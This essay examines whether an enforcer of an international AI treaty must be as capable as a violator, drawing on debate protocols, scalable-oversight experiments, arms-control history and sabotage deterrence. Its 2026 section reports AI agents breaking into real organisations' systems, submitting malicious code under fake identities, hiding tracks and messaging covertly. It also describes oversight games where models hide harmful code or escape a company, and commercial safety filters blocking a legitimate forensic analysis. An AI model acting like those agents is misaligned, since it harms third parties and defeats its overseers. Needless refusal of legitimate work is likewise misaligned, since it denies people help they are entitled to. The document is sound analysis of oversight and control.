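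If the enforcer missed a hidden project, the other parties might still recover. They might have most of the world's chips, while the forbidden system had only one data centre to run on. They could also suspend the limit and build their own system. With 100,000 H100-equivalents at the same efficiency, they could do in ten days the computing that took the hidden project 100. This would restore parity if they had the data and methods ready and the violator didn't pull further ahead in the meantime. (The section on chips discusses how fast a hidden project can catch up or take the lead.) But there would then be two forbidden systems, which is a poor remedy if the fear is that nobody can control such a system.

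The timing objection removes the need for a standing enforcer at the forbidden level, as long as prevention works. It doesn't cover what the parties should do if prevention fails. They would want a plan for that case that doesn't rely on the enforcer being the more capable AI, such as cutting off the site's power or chips.

### Parity under a halt

Whether the enforcer can keep up with permitted AI depends on whether the limit on that AI changes, and under a full halt it stays fixed. More than two dozen researchers proposed a version of a full halt in October 2026, and two of them explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier (the most advanced) models. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones.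 People could keep using the AI they already had.

An enforcer built from the best model that exists on the day of the halt would match every lawful system from then on. It would also introduce no new level of capability.

This assumes the enforcer gets the best model. Companies don't release everything they build, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. If a company or state kept a stronger system to itself, the enforcer would start with a weaker one. The agreement would have to require developers to declare their unreleased models and give the enforcer access to the strongest.

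The frozen level could also rise if researchers found ways to get more out of the same chips. Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* proposes an international body that would ban large-scale training and restrict AI research. Restricting research would help the enforcer remain as capable as the strongest violator, but research is harder to police than a data centre. Scher acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

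### Parity when the limit rises

Most of the recent political discussion is about slowing AI down. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed in a given jurisdiction. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. The capability limit therefore rises in steps, and an enforcer that matches the strongest violator this year may not match it next year.

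Suppose the agreement permits systems up to level 5 now and level 6 from next January. An enforcer at level 5 is adequate until then. After January, the first developer to finish a level-6 system has a system the enforcer can't match. To prevent this, the enforcer must reach level 6 before anyone else does. If it has to be ready by January, someone must build a level-6 system while the limit is still 5, which would break the agreement.

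Building a level-6 enforcer defeats the agreement's purpose if level 6 is dangerous wherever it exists. If builders might lose control of a level-6 system, using it as an enforcer doesn't reduce that risk. If the main danger is instead that many hurried developers would release level-6 systems without adequate safeguards, a single, closely guarded system would be a much smaller risk. The parties plan to allow level 6 anyway, so building the enforcer early only means that the first level-6 system exists sooner.

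Upgrading the enforcer might not require breaking the limit. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which developers couldn't use a much more capable new model to develop the next ones, with an exception for safety work. An international agreement could include the same waiting period and count enforcement as safety work. For example, if Level 6 became legal in January, the first finished Level 6 model would go to the enforcer, and its developer could not use it to build a successor until the upgraded enforcer was working.

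A gap would remain, because during the waiting period the developer has the new model while the enforcer is still adapting it. For those weeks the parties would depend on position, such as having outside evaluators inside the company who could see whether anyone was misusing the model. The period also has to be long enough. Anthropic has imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI starts improving itself in earnest. Six waits of 14 days would add twelve weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add twelve to eighteen months.

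The kind of limit also matters. Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, with an agency blocking the training or deployment of any model that passes a threshold without matching improvements in safety. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes these thresholds as checkpoints where a model would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. Such rules track danger more closely than a compute cap does, but a cap lets an enforcer act early, based on the chips alone. An enforcer that waited for a capability result would lose much of that advantage, because evaluators can measure a model's capability only once the model exists.

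Rivals would also have to accept an arrangement that allowed the country hosting the enforcer to have the world's best AI at every step. They might suspect that enforcement was an excuse for staying ahead, and race to protect themselves. They might also copy the enforcer. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States, about twice the present gap, if it couldn't follow closely by methods such as training on American models' outputs, reusing proven techniques and stealing secrets. An enforcer that exceeded the limit could help rivals advance in the same way unless its makers guarded it unusually well.

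In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which states that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development. An AI enforcer would also need a way to have its upgrades approved. At each upgrade, the people deciding whether to trust the new enforcer would have only AI of the previous level to help them check it, such as level-5 AI for a level-6 enforcer.

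## Whether a weaker checker can catch a stronger system

A checker with weaker AI can sometimes catch a stronger system. Research in computer science since the 1980s has found that a weak checker can catch a far stronger party's lies if that party hands over its work in a form the checker can test.

### Checking an answer and finding one

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, takes 23 attempts, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The difference grows enormously with the size of the number. For a 600-digit product of two large primes, a laptop can still check the answer in well under a second, but no known method would let all of today's ordinary computers find it within a lifetime.

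The checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the factors. A much more intelligent opponent gains nothing by lying about them, because multiplying wrong factors won't give the original number.

Some claims have no short proof. No single document or visit can prove that a state has no undeclared data centre, although an informant can prove that it has one by leading inspectors there.

### Questioning a stronger party

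Interactive proofs let a weak checker test some claims that have no short answer. An untrusted prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that can do only modest calculations but may ask questions.

Suppose a colour-blind inspector has two pens that look identical to her, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them. A prover who can see the difference always answers correctly. If the pens are the same colour, even a superintelligent prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

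In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover. A few years later Adi Shamir, building on other researchers' work, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of problems for which such a verifier can reliably check the prover's answer. PSPACE is the set that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, even if it takes an astronomically long time. PSPACE includes the problem of checking some claims of absence, such as the claim that a huge puzzle has no solution.

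The verifier does this by reducing the claim it has to check. The prover starts with a statement about a vast calculation, and each random question from the verifier replaces it with a statement about a slightly smaller one. If the first statement was false, the prover almost certainly has to make another false statement at every step. The last calculation is small enough for the verifier to do alone. The parity claim is therefore wrong for contests of this kind, however large the gap between the two sides.

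### Debate before a weak judge

Interactive proofs need claims in exact mathematical form, and most questions about a treaty breach don't have that form. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method that might also work in ordinary language. Two strong AI systems, trained with rewards for winning, argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. If the method works, one system can expose the other's lie in a way the judge can follow.

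Suppose a state has 1,024 delivery notes for AI chips, and its AI claims that they add up to 50,000 chips. A rival's AI says the total is false. The state's AI must then give a subtotal for each half of the notes, and the rival's AI picks the half it disputes. They keep halving the disputed notes until, after ten rounds, only one is left, and the judge reads it. If the original total is false, at least one subtotal is false in every round, so the rival's AI can always pick a half that contains an error. The judge does ten small additions and reads one note out of 1,024. But both AIs need to see all the notes, and the notes have to be genuine.

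With perfect play, debate allows a judge with modest computing power to settle any problem in PSPACE, but in the original version the honest debater might need enormous computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 100, the honest debater could need a million steps (100<sup>3</sup>) while the dishonest one uses about 10<sup>30</sup> (2<sup>100</sup>). So neither the judge nor the honest debater has to match the dishonest debater's computing power.

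The guarantee takes more work when a small error in one step can greatly change the final answer. In one of these protocols, detailed by Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the judge needs about four times as many samples to settle a disputed step if the answer becomes twice as sensitive to such errors. A dishonest debater can also try to build an argument so tangled that its opponent knows it contains a flaw but can't find it. Later protocols try to deal with this.

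Holland and colleagues also warn that a debate can do harm even when it reaches the correct verdict. A debater can usually win with many true arguments, so it can choose the ones that also serve another purpose. In their mathematical model, small biases in what a debater reports don't change who wins, but the hidden information those biases carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In an enforcement case, the accused state's AI might lose the argument about its data centre and still shape what officials believe about a third country.

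People might also be worse judges than the theory assumes. The 2018 proposal included only a basic experiment on images, and it acknowledged that learning whether debate works with human judges would take significant research. A simpler arrangement has produced some encouraging evidence. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than people did without it. But the assistant wasn't trying to mislead them, as a violator's AI would be.

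### Mathematical proofs in 2026

Factoring, interactive proofs and debate all require the stronger party to submit something the weaker one can test. Mathematics now provides a large practical example. On 6 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model produced in an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a language in which the author spells out every step so that a computer can check it.

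Lean's final checker is a small program with no mathematical insight. It tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it can reject a bad proof however intelligent the author is. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, but anyone can search for that word. Quartz reported that the ten earlier results OpenAI released in August contained no such gaps. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author claims.

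When a proof has no formal version, human experts have to check it. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised October results could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. About 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version at that point. Translating a proof into Lean takes extra work, and the party with the strong AI is usually best placed to do it.

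A formal proof also doesn't show how its author produced it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, as saying that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate the results. An enforcer of an agreement that limits compute would face a similar problem, because it would need to know how many operations went into a model, and the finished model doesn't prove that.

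### When the violator submits nothing

If a state hides a data centre, the enforcer cannot check it, and even flawless proofs about the state's declared data centres would reveal nothing about the hidden one.

The enforcer then has to search, while the violator chooses where to hide and what false evidence to leave. Results such as IP = PSPACE don't establish how capable a searcher has to be. Greater capability could well help, because the enforcer has to think of a hiding place before it can look there.

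In a proof, the verifier accepts a claim only if the prover convinces it, so a prover that refuses to answer loses. But a suspect who refuses to answer an investigator usually goes free unless the investigator finds other evidence. An agreement can put the burden of proof on the parties, as the verifier does on the prover, by treating a failure to demonstrate compliance as a violation.

### Making the parties prove compliance

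Shifting the burden of proof works only if an honest party can meet it. No state can prove that it has no hidden building, so a rule requiring such proof would put every state in breach. The agreement has to require something a state can show. For example, it could require each owner to account for every AI chip it has ever received, and count any missing chip as a breach. The enforcer could then act without first finding the missing chips. This would not cover chips that were never recorded.

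Under such a rule, a violator gains less from being intelligent. It can no longer succeed by saying nothing and has to invent records that match ones it doesn't control, like the accountants facing a tax auditor. An honest party can use equally capable AI to make its own records easier to check.

The rule can also cover safety. An agreement could require developers to show that a model is safe before release, instead of requiring an inspector to show that it is dangerous. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is an early sketch of such an argument. But the claim that a model is safe is much harder to put in checkable form than the claim that certain chips are in a certain building.

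These checks also burden honest parties, partly by exposing their secrets. To prove what its chips were doing, a state might have to reveal military work or commercial designs. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier of a claim without revealing anything else, could reduce how much the state has to disclose. The inspector with the pens learns that they differ in colour, but not which one is red. However, producing such a proof for a long computation usually takes many times as much computing as the original work, which is a serious obstacle for large training runs.

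Some honest parties will also fail to prove compliance. Suppose the agreement covers 1,000 honest data centres, and each has a 1 per cent chance every year of failing because of a broken sensor or a lost record. The enforcer would find about ten innocent sites in breach every year. If one cheating site also failed, ten of the eleven findings would be wrong. The parties could allow 30 days to repair the records, but a cheat would get the same 30 days, nearly a third of the time the hidden project needs for training.

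A government may fail to prove compliance because it is guilty, disorganised, or too proud to cooperate fully, and an enforcer that sees only the failure can't tell which. Iraq said that it had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons, but it had kept poor records of the destruction and couldn't satisfy UN inspectors. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles.

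### Measuring oversight across a capability gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests how well weaker AI can oversee stronger AI that is trying to win. AI models played four games in which a "Guard" oversees a "Houdini" that tries to deceive or evade it. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion. In the debate game, the Guard judges which of two debaters is right. In a coding game, the Guard inspects programs for harmful functions the Houdini has hidden. In a wargame, the Guard tries to stop a simulated AI from escaping a fictional company, while another model narrates the events.

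The researchers used the Elo system from chess to rate every model separately as Guard and as Houdini. They compared these ratings with a general rating, based on people's votes for chatbots' answers, to estimate how each skill changes as a model becomes more capable overall.

They then considered nested scalable oversight, their term for a chain of checks in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted checker for a still stronger one. The parties would be doing something close to this if they used each generation of enforcer to check the next. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances at each step.

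For a gap of 400 points in general rating between the first Guard and the final Houdini, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Coding | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the system being overseen is stronger. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing between the two sides would be right half the time in a single debate. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the US requirement that nuclear reactors have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

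How much general ability helped each side depended on the game. In Mafia, it improved detection more than deception. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the coding game, general ability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards, mainly because more capable Houdinis more often wrote hidden functions that worked. They were no better at getting a working function past the Guard.

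Dividing a large gap into smaller steps, with a check at each, can make oversight less likely to succeed. In a game that favours neither side, where skill rises point for point with general rating and ratings work as they do in chess, a single check across a 400-point gap succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. Two checks across 200 points each succeed 24 per cent of the time, so both succeed only about 6 per cent of the time. If the game's rules favour the Guard by 400 points, a single check across the full gap succeeds half the time, and splitting the gap in two raises the chance to about 58 per cent. Small steps therefore help the people upgrading an enforcer only if something else already gives them an advantage, such as the right to read the new system's reasoning or test it in isolation.

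These are simple games played by models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4o, so the percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a treaty. The hidden functions were simpler than real attacks, and a model that acts out an escape in a game may not be able to do it in practice. The debate results also depend on the debaters opposing each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a weaker overseer will usually win without rules that help it.

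### Who noticed the breaches of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 give some evidence about detection outside the laboratory. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents did most of the damage between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July about unusual account activity led OpenAI to evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives this sequence.

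Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack, with the help of ordinary AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a system that uses language models to sort through security records flagged the intrusion by connecting several warning signs. The company first tried to analyse the evidence with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked it. It then used GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. GLM-5.2 was probably weaker than the unreleased OpenAI model that led the attack, but it had the records to work from and didn't have to outmanoeuvre the attackers.

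Hugging Face had detected the breach, but the records didn't show whose agents were responsible. That information came from OpenAI, which operated them. OpenAI also had transcripts of the agents' reasoning, and later gave about 1,300 of them to METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, for an independent investigation. A state running a hidden project would have similar records and strong reasons to withhold them.

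OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board. They decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier. A more capable detector might have made the danger clearer, but the existing one had already flagged the activity, and the people on call misjudged how serious it was.

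A similar case occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused it. The agent may well have been the better programmer, but the project's rules required it to submit the code for review, and the maintainer could reject it.

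AISI itself noticed through a different kind of evidence, unusual traffic leaving a test system, which its general security monitoring flagged on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the agents had been acting out of bounds since 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran, and it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance made the difference between failure and success. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in these tests, though tests with less access may be less realistic.

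Anthropic's breaches took much longer to find. On 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 past test runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Identifying all three incidents took two days, though the earliest evidence had been in the transcripts since April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also reports that the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

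These cases show that people and fairly ordinary software can catch very capable agents. They can't show how often, because unnoticed breaches aren't in the record. If investigators caught ten breaches, the detection rate is 100 per cent if there were no others, but 10 per cent if there were 90 more. AISI is auditing its past tests for this reason. The known cases may also have been easier to catch. The agents were trying to complete tests, and though some hid their tracks, none had a government's resources or months to prepare a cover story.

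The parties to an agreement could estimate what share of violations their inspectors miss by secretly staging some, as airports test screeners with dummy weapons. If inspectors found 15 of 20 staged violations, that would suggest a detection rate of about 75 per cent for violations of that kind. But the people staging them can only use tricks they can think of, so the estimate would be least reliable for a violator with much more capable AI.

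## Whether enforcing against states needs superior force

Detecting a breach does little to stop it if the state responsible can ignore the enforcer, and a nuclear-armed government need not obey anyone. Long before AI existed, writers argued over whether such states need a stronger power above them, and many of the best arguments date from the first twenty years of nuclear weapons.

### A power to overawe them all

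In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them can't rely on promises, since whoever keeps his word first puts himself at the mercy of someone who may not. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote. He proposed a sovereign strong enough to overawe everyone.

Hobbes's sovereign doesn't have to be stronger or cleverer than his subjects, although this sounds like the parity claim. Hobbes thought people so nearly equal that the weakest could kill the strongest by a trick or with a few friends. A king overawes his subjects because most of them will help him against any one of them.

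Hobbes did not conclude that kings needed a ruler above them. He wrote that kings faced one another like gladiators, but that their subjects could still work behind the frontiers, which made this situation less miserable than lawlessness among individuals. Nuclear weapons weakened this argument because frontiers no longer protected the people behind them.

### Plans for a supreme force

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. Violators would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted atomic weapons banned first and refused to surrender its veto, and the plan was never adopted. Removing the veto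 would have made it easier to condemn a great power, but enforcing the punishment would still have required someone to fight it.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the American study that Baruch built on, relied less on punishment than his plan did. It proposed spreading the authority's plants among several countries, so that if a state seized the plants on its own soil, its rivals would still have theirs and enough warning to use them.

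In *World Peace Through World Law* (second edition, 1960), the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed a UN Peace Force with a standing strength of 200,000 to 600,000. Under the plan, no state could supply more than 3 per cent of the force, and the twelve most populous states could neither host its bases nor provide its top commanders. Sohn suggested bases on islands such as Malta, Iceland and Zanzibar. The United States alone had about 2.5 million people in uniform in 1960, so the Peace Force could be supreme only if all states disarmed.

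The American government adopted the same idea in its programme *Freedom from War* (1961). States would reduce their forces in three stages while the Peace Force grew, until no state had the military power to challenge it. They would keep only the forces they needed to maintain order at home. The plan would meet the parity claim mostly by weakening possible violators, much as a full halt on AI would meet it by stopping them from becoming more capable.

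*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), which examines the American proposal, argues that a force beyond challenge must also be safe from any disarmed state that might withhold the factories and supplies it depends on. Some readers of the manuscript had suggested letting states keep their arms industries and run them as agents of the world body. The article replies that such an agent wouldn't have real autonomy. To secure the force's supremacy, states would have to give up much of their control over industry as well as their armies.

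An AI enforcer would have a similar problem if it ran on chips in one country's data centres, because that country could switch it off no matter how capable it was.

### What a world force would have to be able to do

The economist Thomas Schelling's *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) considers how such a force would deal with industrial countries that had once possessed nuclear weapons. Schelling didn't expect anyone to find an ideal strategy for it, since the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had trouble finding their own.

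*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, asks whether a world police authority would suffer from the same weaknesses as national forces. The authority's threats might lack credibility, as the American threat of massive nuclear retaliation did when the provocation was small. A surprise attack might destroy it. Its governing body might be unable to make a terrible collective decision in response to a small violation.

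The first of these bears on whether the force would need nuclear weapons. If a state had secretly kept ten bombs, a force without any could hardly make it surrender them. But a force that relied on bombs could not credibly threaten a state that built one forbidden factory, because nobody would expect it to destroy a city over that. To cover both cases, Clark and Sohn gave the Peace Force conventional arms and kept a nuclear reserve in a separate agency, for use only if a state had used nuclear weapons or was about to. The parties to an AI agreement could also hold a forbidden-level system in reserve, but it would help only against a violator that already had one, and it might be dangerous to keep even if nobody ever switched it on.

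A well-placed force could need less strength. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* dismisses Clark and Sohn's island bases and finds Schelling's idea of stationing the force inside the large industrial countries much more practical. A few thousand soldiers next to a weapons factory could occupy it in an hour, while an army coming from Malta would have to fight its way there. But a state could surround the soldiers next to the factory, so they would delay the state more than they would guarantee victory.

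Such a force would also need plans for war against its own members, including plans to invade countries that paid for it and voted on its orders. Schelling pointed out that NATO couldn't acknowledge some contingencies, let alone plan for them, because they were too politically sensitive. An AI enforcer would need a plan for disabling American and Chinese data centres, and both governments would want to see it.

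### How quickly a disarmed state could rearm

Nearly half a century later, Schelling (2009) doubted in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that a disarmed world would be safe. He suggests asking how many bombs a state could make, and by when, instead of whether it has the bomb. The United States took about five years to make its first two. He thought India, which had already made some, might need a few weeks or less.

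Schelling expected that after nuclear disarmament, every former nuclear power would keep plans to rearm at short notice and to destroy its rivals' facilities first. Whoever got the first few weapons could use them to stop everyone else. It would be a tense world in which every crisis was a nuclear crisis.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that major powers would have disarmed only if they had accepted that a few nuclear weapons are poor at defeating armies. It added that they would also have set up strong enforcement with a swift conventional response, so they would have less reason to rush for a bomb or to panic if a rival did. This is a fair point about the first few bombs, but it depends on a swift response that nobody has managed to arrange.

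AI would probably shorten the schedule. States would still have their chips and engineers during a halt, and 100,000 H100-equivalents could do the hidden project's whole training run in ten days. An enforcer that needed three weeks to assemble a coalition would be too late to stop a state that openly quit the agreement, even if the coalition were overwhelmingly stronger.

### After detection

Superior force may also go unused. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of being found out deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He examined four kinds of consequence: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures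 that go further. In a 1961 article, he asked what should happen after a violation is detected.

According to Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Iklé thought world opinion was powerless, partly because people forget so quickly. He expected economic sanctions to work better against cautious violators than adventurous ones, and doubted that sanctions would last without military measures to back them up.

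Restoring the old balance doesn't deter much either. A government that never valued the agreement loses nothing if its rivals go back to arming, so any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. (In Gan's example, going back to the race was itself a penalty.) Iklé therefore wanted the injured states to be ready to build up their forces until the violator was worse off than before. This would cost them money and risk a more intense arms race, which he called a double sacrifice.

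Governments strong enough to use force have often chosen not to. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when the United States was far stronger than China. It held back, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

### Weak inspectors with strong friends

Arms control inspectors are far weaker than the states they inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no soldiers, and neither does the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty banning chemical weapons. Both can report a state to others and ask them to act.

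The OPCW's most dramatic success came in Syria. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan under which Syria joined the treaty and gave up its stockpile. The last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014, during a civil war. The inspectors could not have forced Syria to do any of this. The success was incomplete, because Syria hadn't declared everything. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

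Inspectors in North Korea found evidence that the country had understated its plutonium production, but other governments failed to stop it from building a bomb. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The agency's analysis of samples from the plant indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and the next month North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 a deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production. Roberts notes that the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, gave sanctions much of the credit. The deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, and it tested a bomb in October 2006.

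More capable inspectors would have made little difference after February 1993, since the IAEA had already found that North Korea's declaration was false. The United States was vastly stronger than North Korea, but North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and nobody was willing to risk that. The North Korean and Syrian cases count against the claim that inspectors must be as capable as the states they inspect. They don't show that enforcement can work without superior force, because Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons under threat of American air strikes.

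Roberts explains that coalitions often fail to form because distant cheating doesn't threaten most members. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq. In 2001, he found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime. Governments should unite more readily against a forbidden AI system if they believe it could kill everyone. If most of them think it would only make one country richer, they may well show as little interest as Middle Eastern members did in North Korea.

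They would also have to believe the accusation. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would accept as authoritative and impartial. In the 1980s the United States failed to persuade many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its clients were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia, and Roberts thinks the episode damaged American credibility for years. He adds that allies may find it convenient to argue about evidence, since accepting it would oblige them to act. China would have an easy excuse to dispute an accusation made by an AI system that an American company had trained.

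### Enforcement by exclusion

Some rules are enforced without the threat of force. In *Outcasting* (2011), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that much of international law is enforced by denying violators the benefits of cooperation. They compare this with medieval Iceland, which had courts but no police, and with the Church's power to excommunicate. Their modern examples include the World Trade Organization, which can authorise an injured member to withdraw trade benefits from the state that injured it.

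The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is another of their examples. It bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with states outside the agreement, and every UN member state has since joined. The chemical weapons treaty has a similar rule. Roberts notes that it prohibits selling certain chemicals with both military and industrial uses to non-members.

Parties to an agreement can enforce it by exclusion if they control something a violator wants and agree to withhold it. None of them needs to be stronger or more intelligent than the violator. An AI agreement could cut violators off from chips, software updates or foreign markets. Medieval Iceland also excluded lawbreakers, but its practice was harsher than a trade rule because anyone could lawfully kill a full outlaw.

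Exclusion works slowly, and it works best on states that trade a lot. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being among the most isolated countries in the world. A state that had stockpiled 10,000 chips before the other parties cut it off could finish a 100-day training run long before the exclusion hurt, so the threat of exclusion would have to deter the state from starting the run.

### Deterrence by sabotage

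Destroying an AI project may be much easier than building one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this already restrains the great powers, because if a state races for AI that would let it dominate the others, or risks losing control of such a system, its rivals will disable the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

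Rivals could respond in increasingly drastic ways. They would begin with espionage, then have insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. They would next launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations, and then fire missiles at the data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary. As the most drastic step, a rival could threaten things unrelated to AI.

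They don't think a state could protect itself by burying the data centre. Construction would take three to five times as long, and the project's total cost would run to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still bribe insiders, break into its networks, or sabotage it during construction. If they are right, a saboteur needs some skill at breaking things but not an AI that matches the target's, because a crude attack on a power transformer works however capable the AI it powers is.

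But rivals have to know where the transformer is. The argument about burial concerns the largest supercomputer in the world, which is visible to any satellite. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would use perhaps 15 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. Quieter forms of sabotage also make poor warnings because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, a training run can go wrong for many innocent reasons. This gives the saboteur cover, but a government that blames a bug will start again. So rivals have to make their readiness to sabotage widely known, even if they hide the individual acts.

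Sabotage could support an agreement as well as replace one. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a treaty without the threat of force to fail. They suggest using the threat to obtain inspections, since a state would rather show that its data centre runs ordinary services than lose it. The United States and China might each accept that bargain from the other, but most countries couldn't carry out the threat against either.

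### Force under an AI treaty

The best-developed rules for using force are in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and create an International Superintelligence Agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on the agency's 15-member Executive Council but no veto.

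A party that suspects another of a violation must first ask for an explanation, which is due within five days. A majority of the Council can then order a challenge inspection, and the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

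Suppose an informant exposes the hidden data centre on day 90 of its training run. The explanation and the order to open the site could take until day 96, even if the Council votes at once. That leaves four days to inspect, reach a finding and act. For such cases, the draft lets any party act alone without waiting for the Council, if it has credible evidence and the action is necessary and proportionate. Force should be a last resort, but in an emergency a state may skip sanctions and the other preliminaries. It must publish what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

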